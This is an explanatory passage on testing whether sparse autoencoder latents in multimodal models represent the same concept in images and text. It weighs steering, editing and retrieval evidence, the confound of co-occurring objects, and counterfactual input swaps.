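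Kaushik and colleagues' violin example provides only the first kind of evidence. They chose the latent because the word with the CLAP embedding closest to its decoder direction was "violin". Adding that direction to a text embedding could therefore retrieve violin music just because CLAP places the word near the sound. Comparing the results with those from adding the word's own embedding would show whether the latent contributes anything more.

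Lee and colleagues' editing test provides both, because captions determine which text latent to use and the matched image latent supplies the edit. If the match were wrong, the search would probably move toward another object.

Search results were scored against human labels, and the matches came from a different dataset than the test photographs. This makes the method's success stronger evidence of shared meaning than overlapping top examples, but an average over 80 objects does not show that any particular pair is correct.

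Lanza and colleagues set a latent in a language model to 60, about 20 times its usual activation, while the model wrote a story about a person, with or without a picture. The story generally changed more with a picture, and the latent they had classified as multimodal seemed to affect it most. But they tried only one latent of each type, and such an extreme value may have effects that normal activations don't.

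These tests can still give the wrong answer when two concepts often occur together. Beds and lamps often appear in the same photographs, so a latent could respond to beds in images and to the word "lamp" in captions. Its top examples would have similar labels in both streams, and it would help match bedroom photographs with their captions. An edit might also seem to work, because adding the bed direction would retrieve bedroom photographs, many of which contain lamps.

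Changing the inputs one detail at a time can separate such concepts. If latent 279 represents cats in both streams, replacing "cat" with "dog" in "a cat on a sofa" should sharply lower its text value, and replacing the cat in the photograph with a dog should sharply lower its image value. Replacing the sofa with a chair should have little effect on either.
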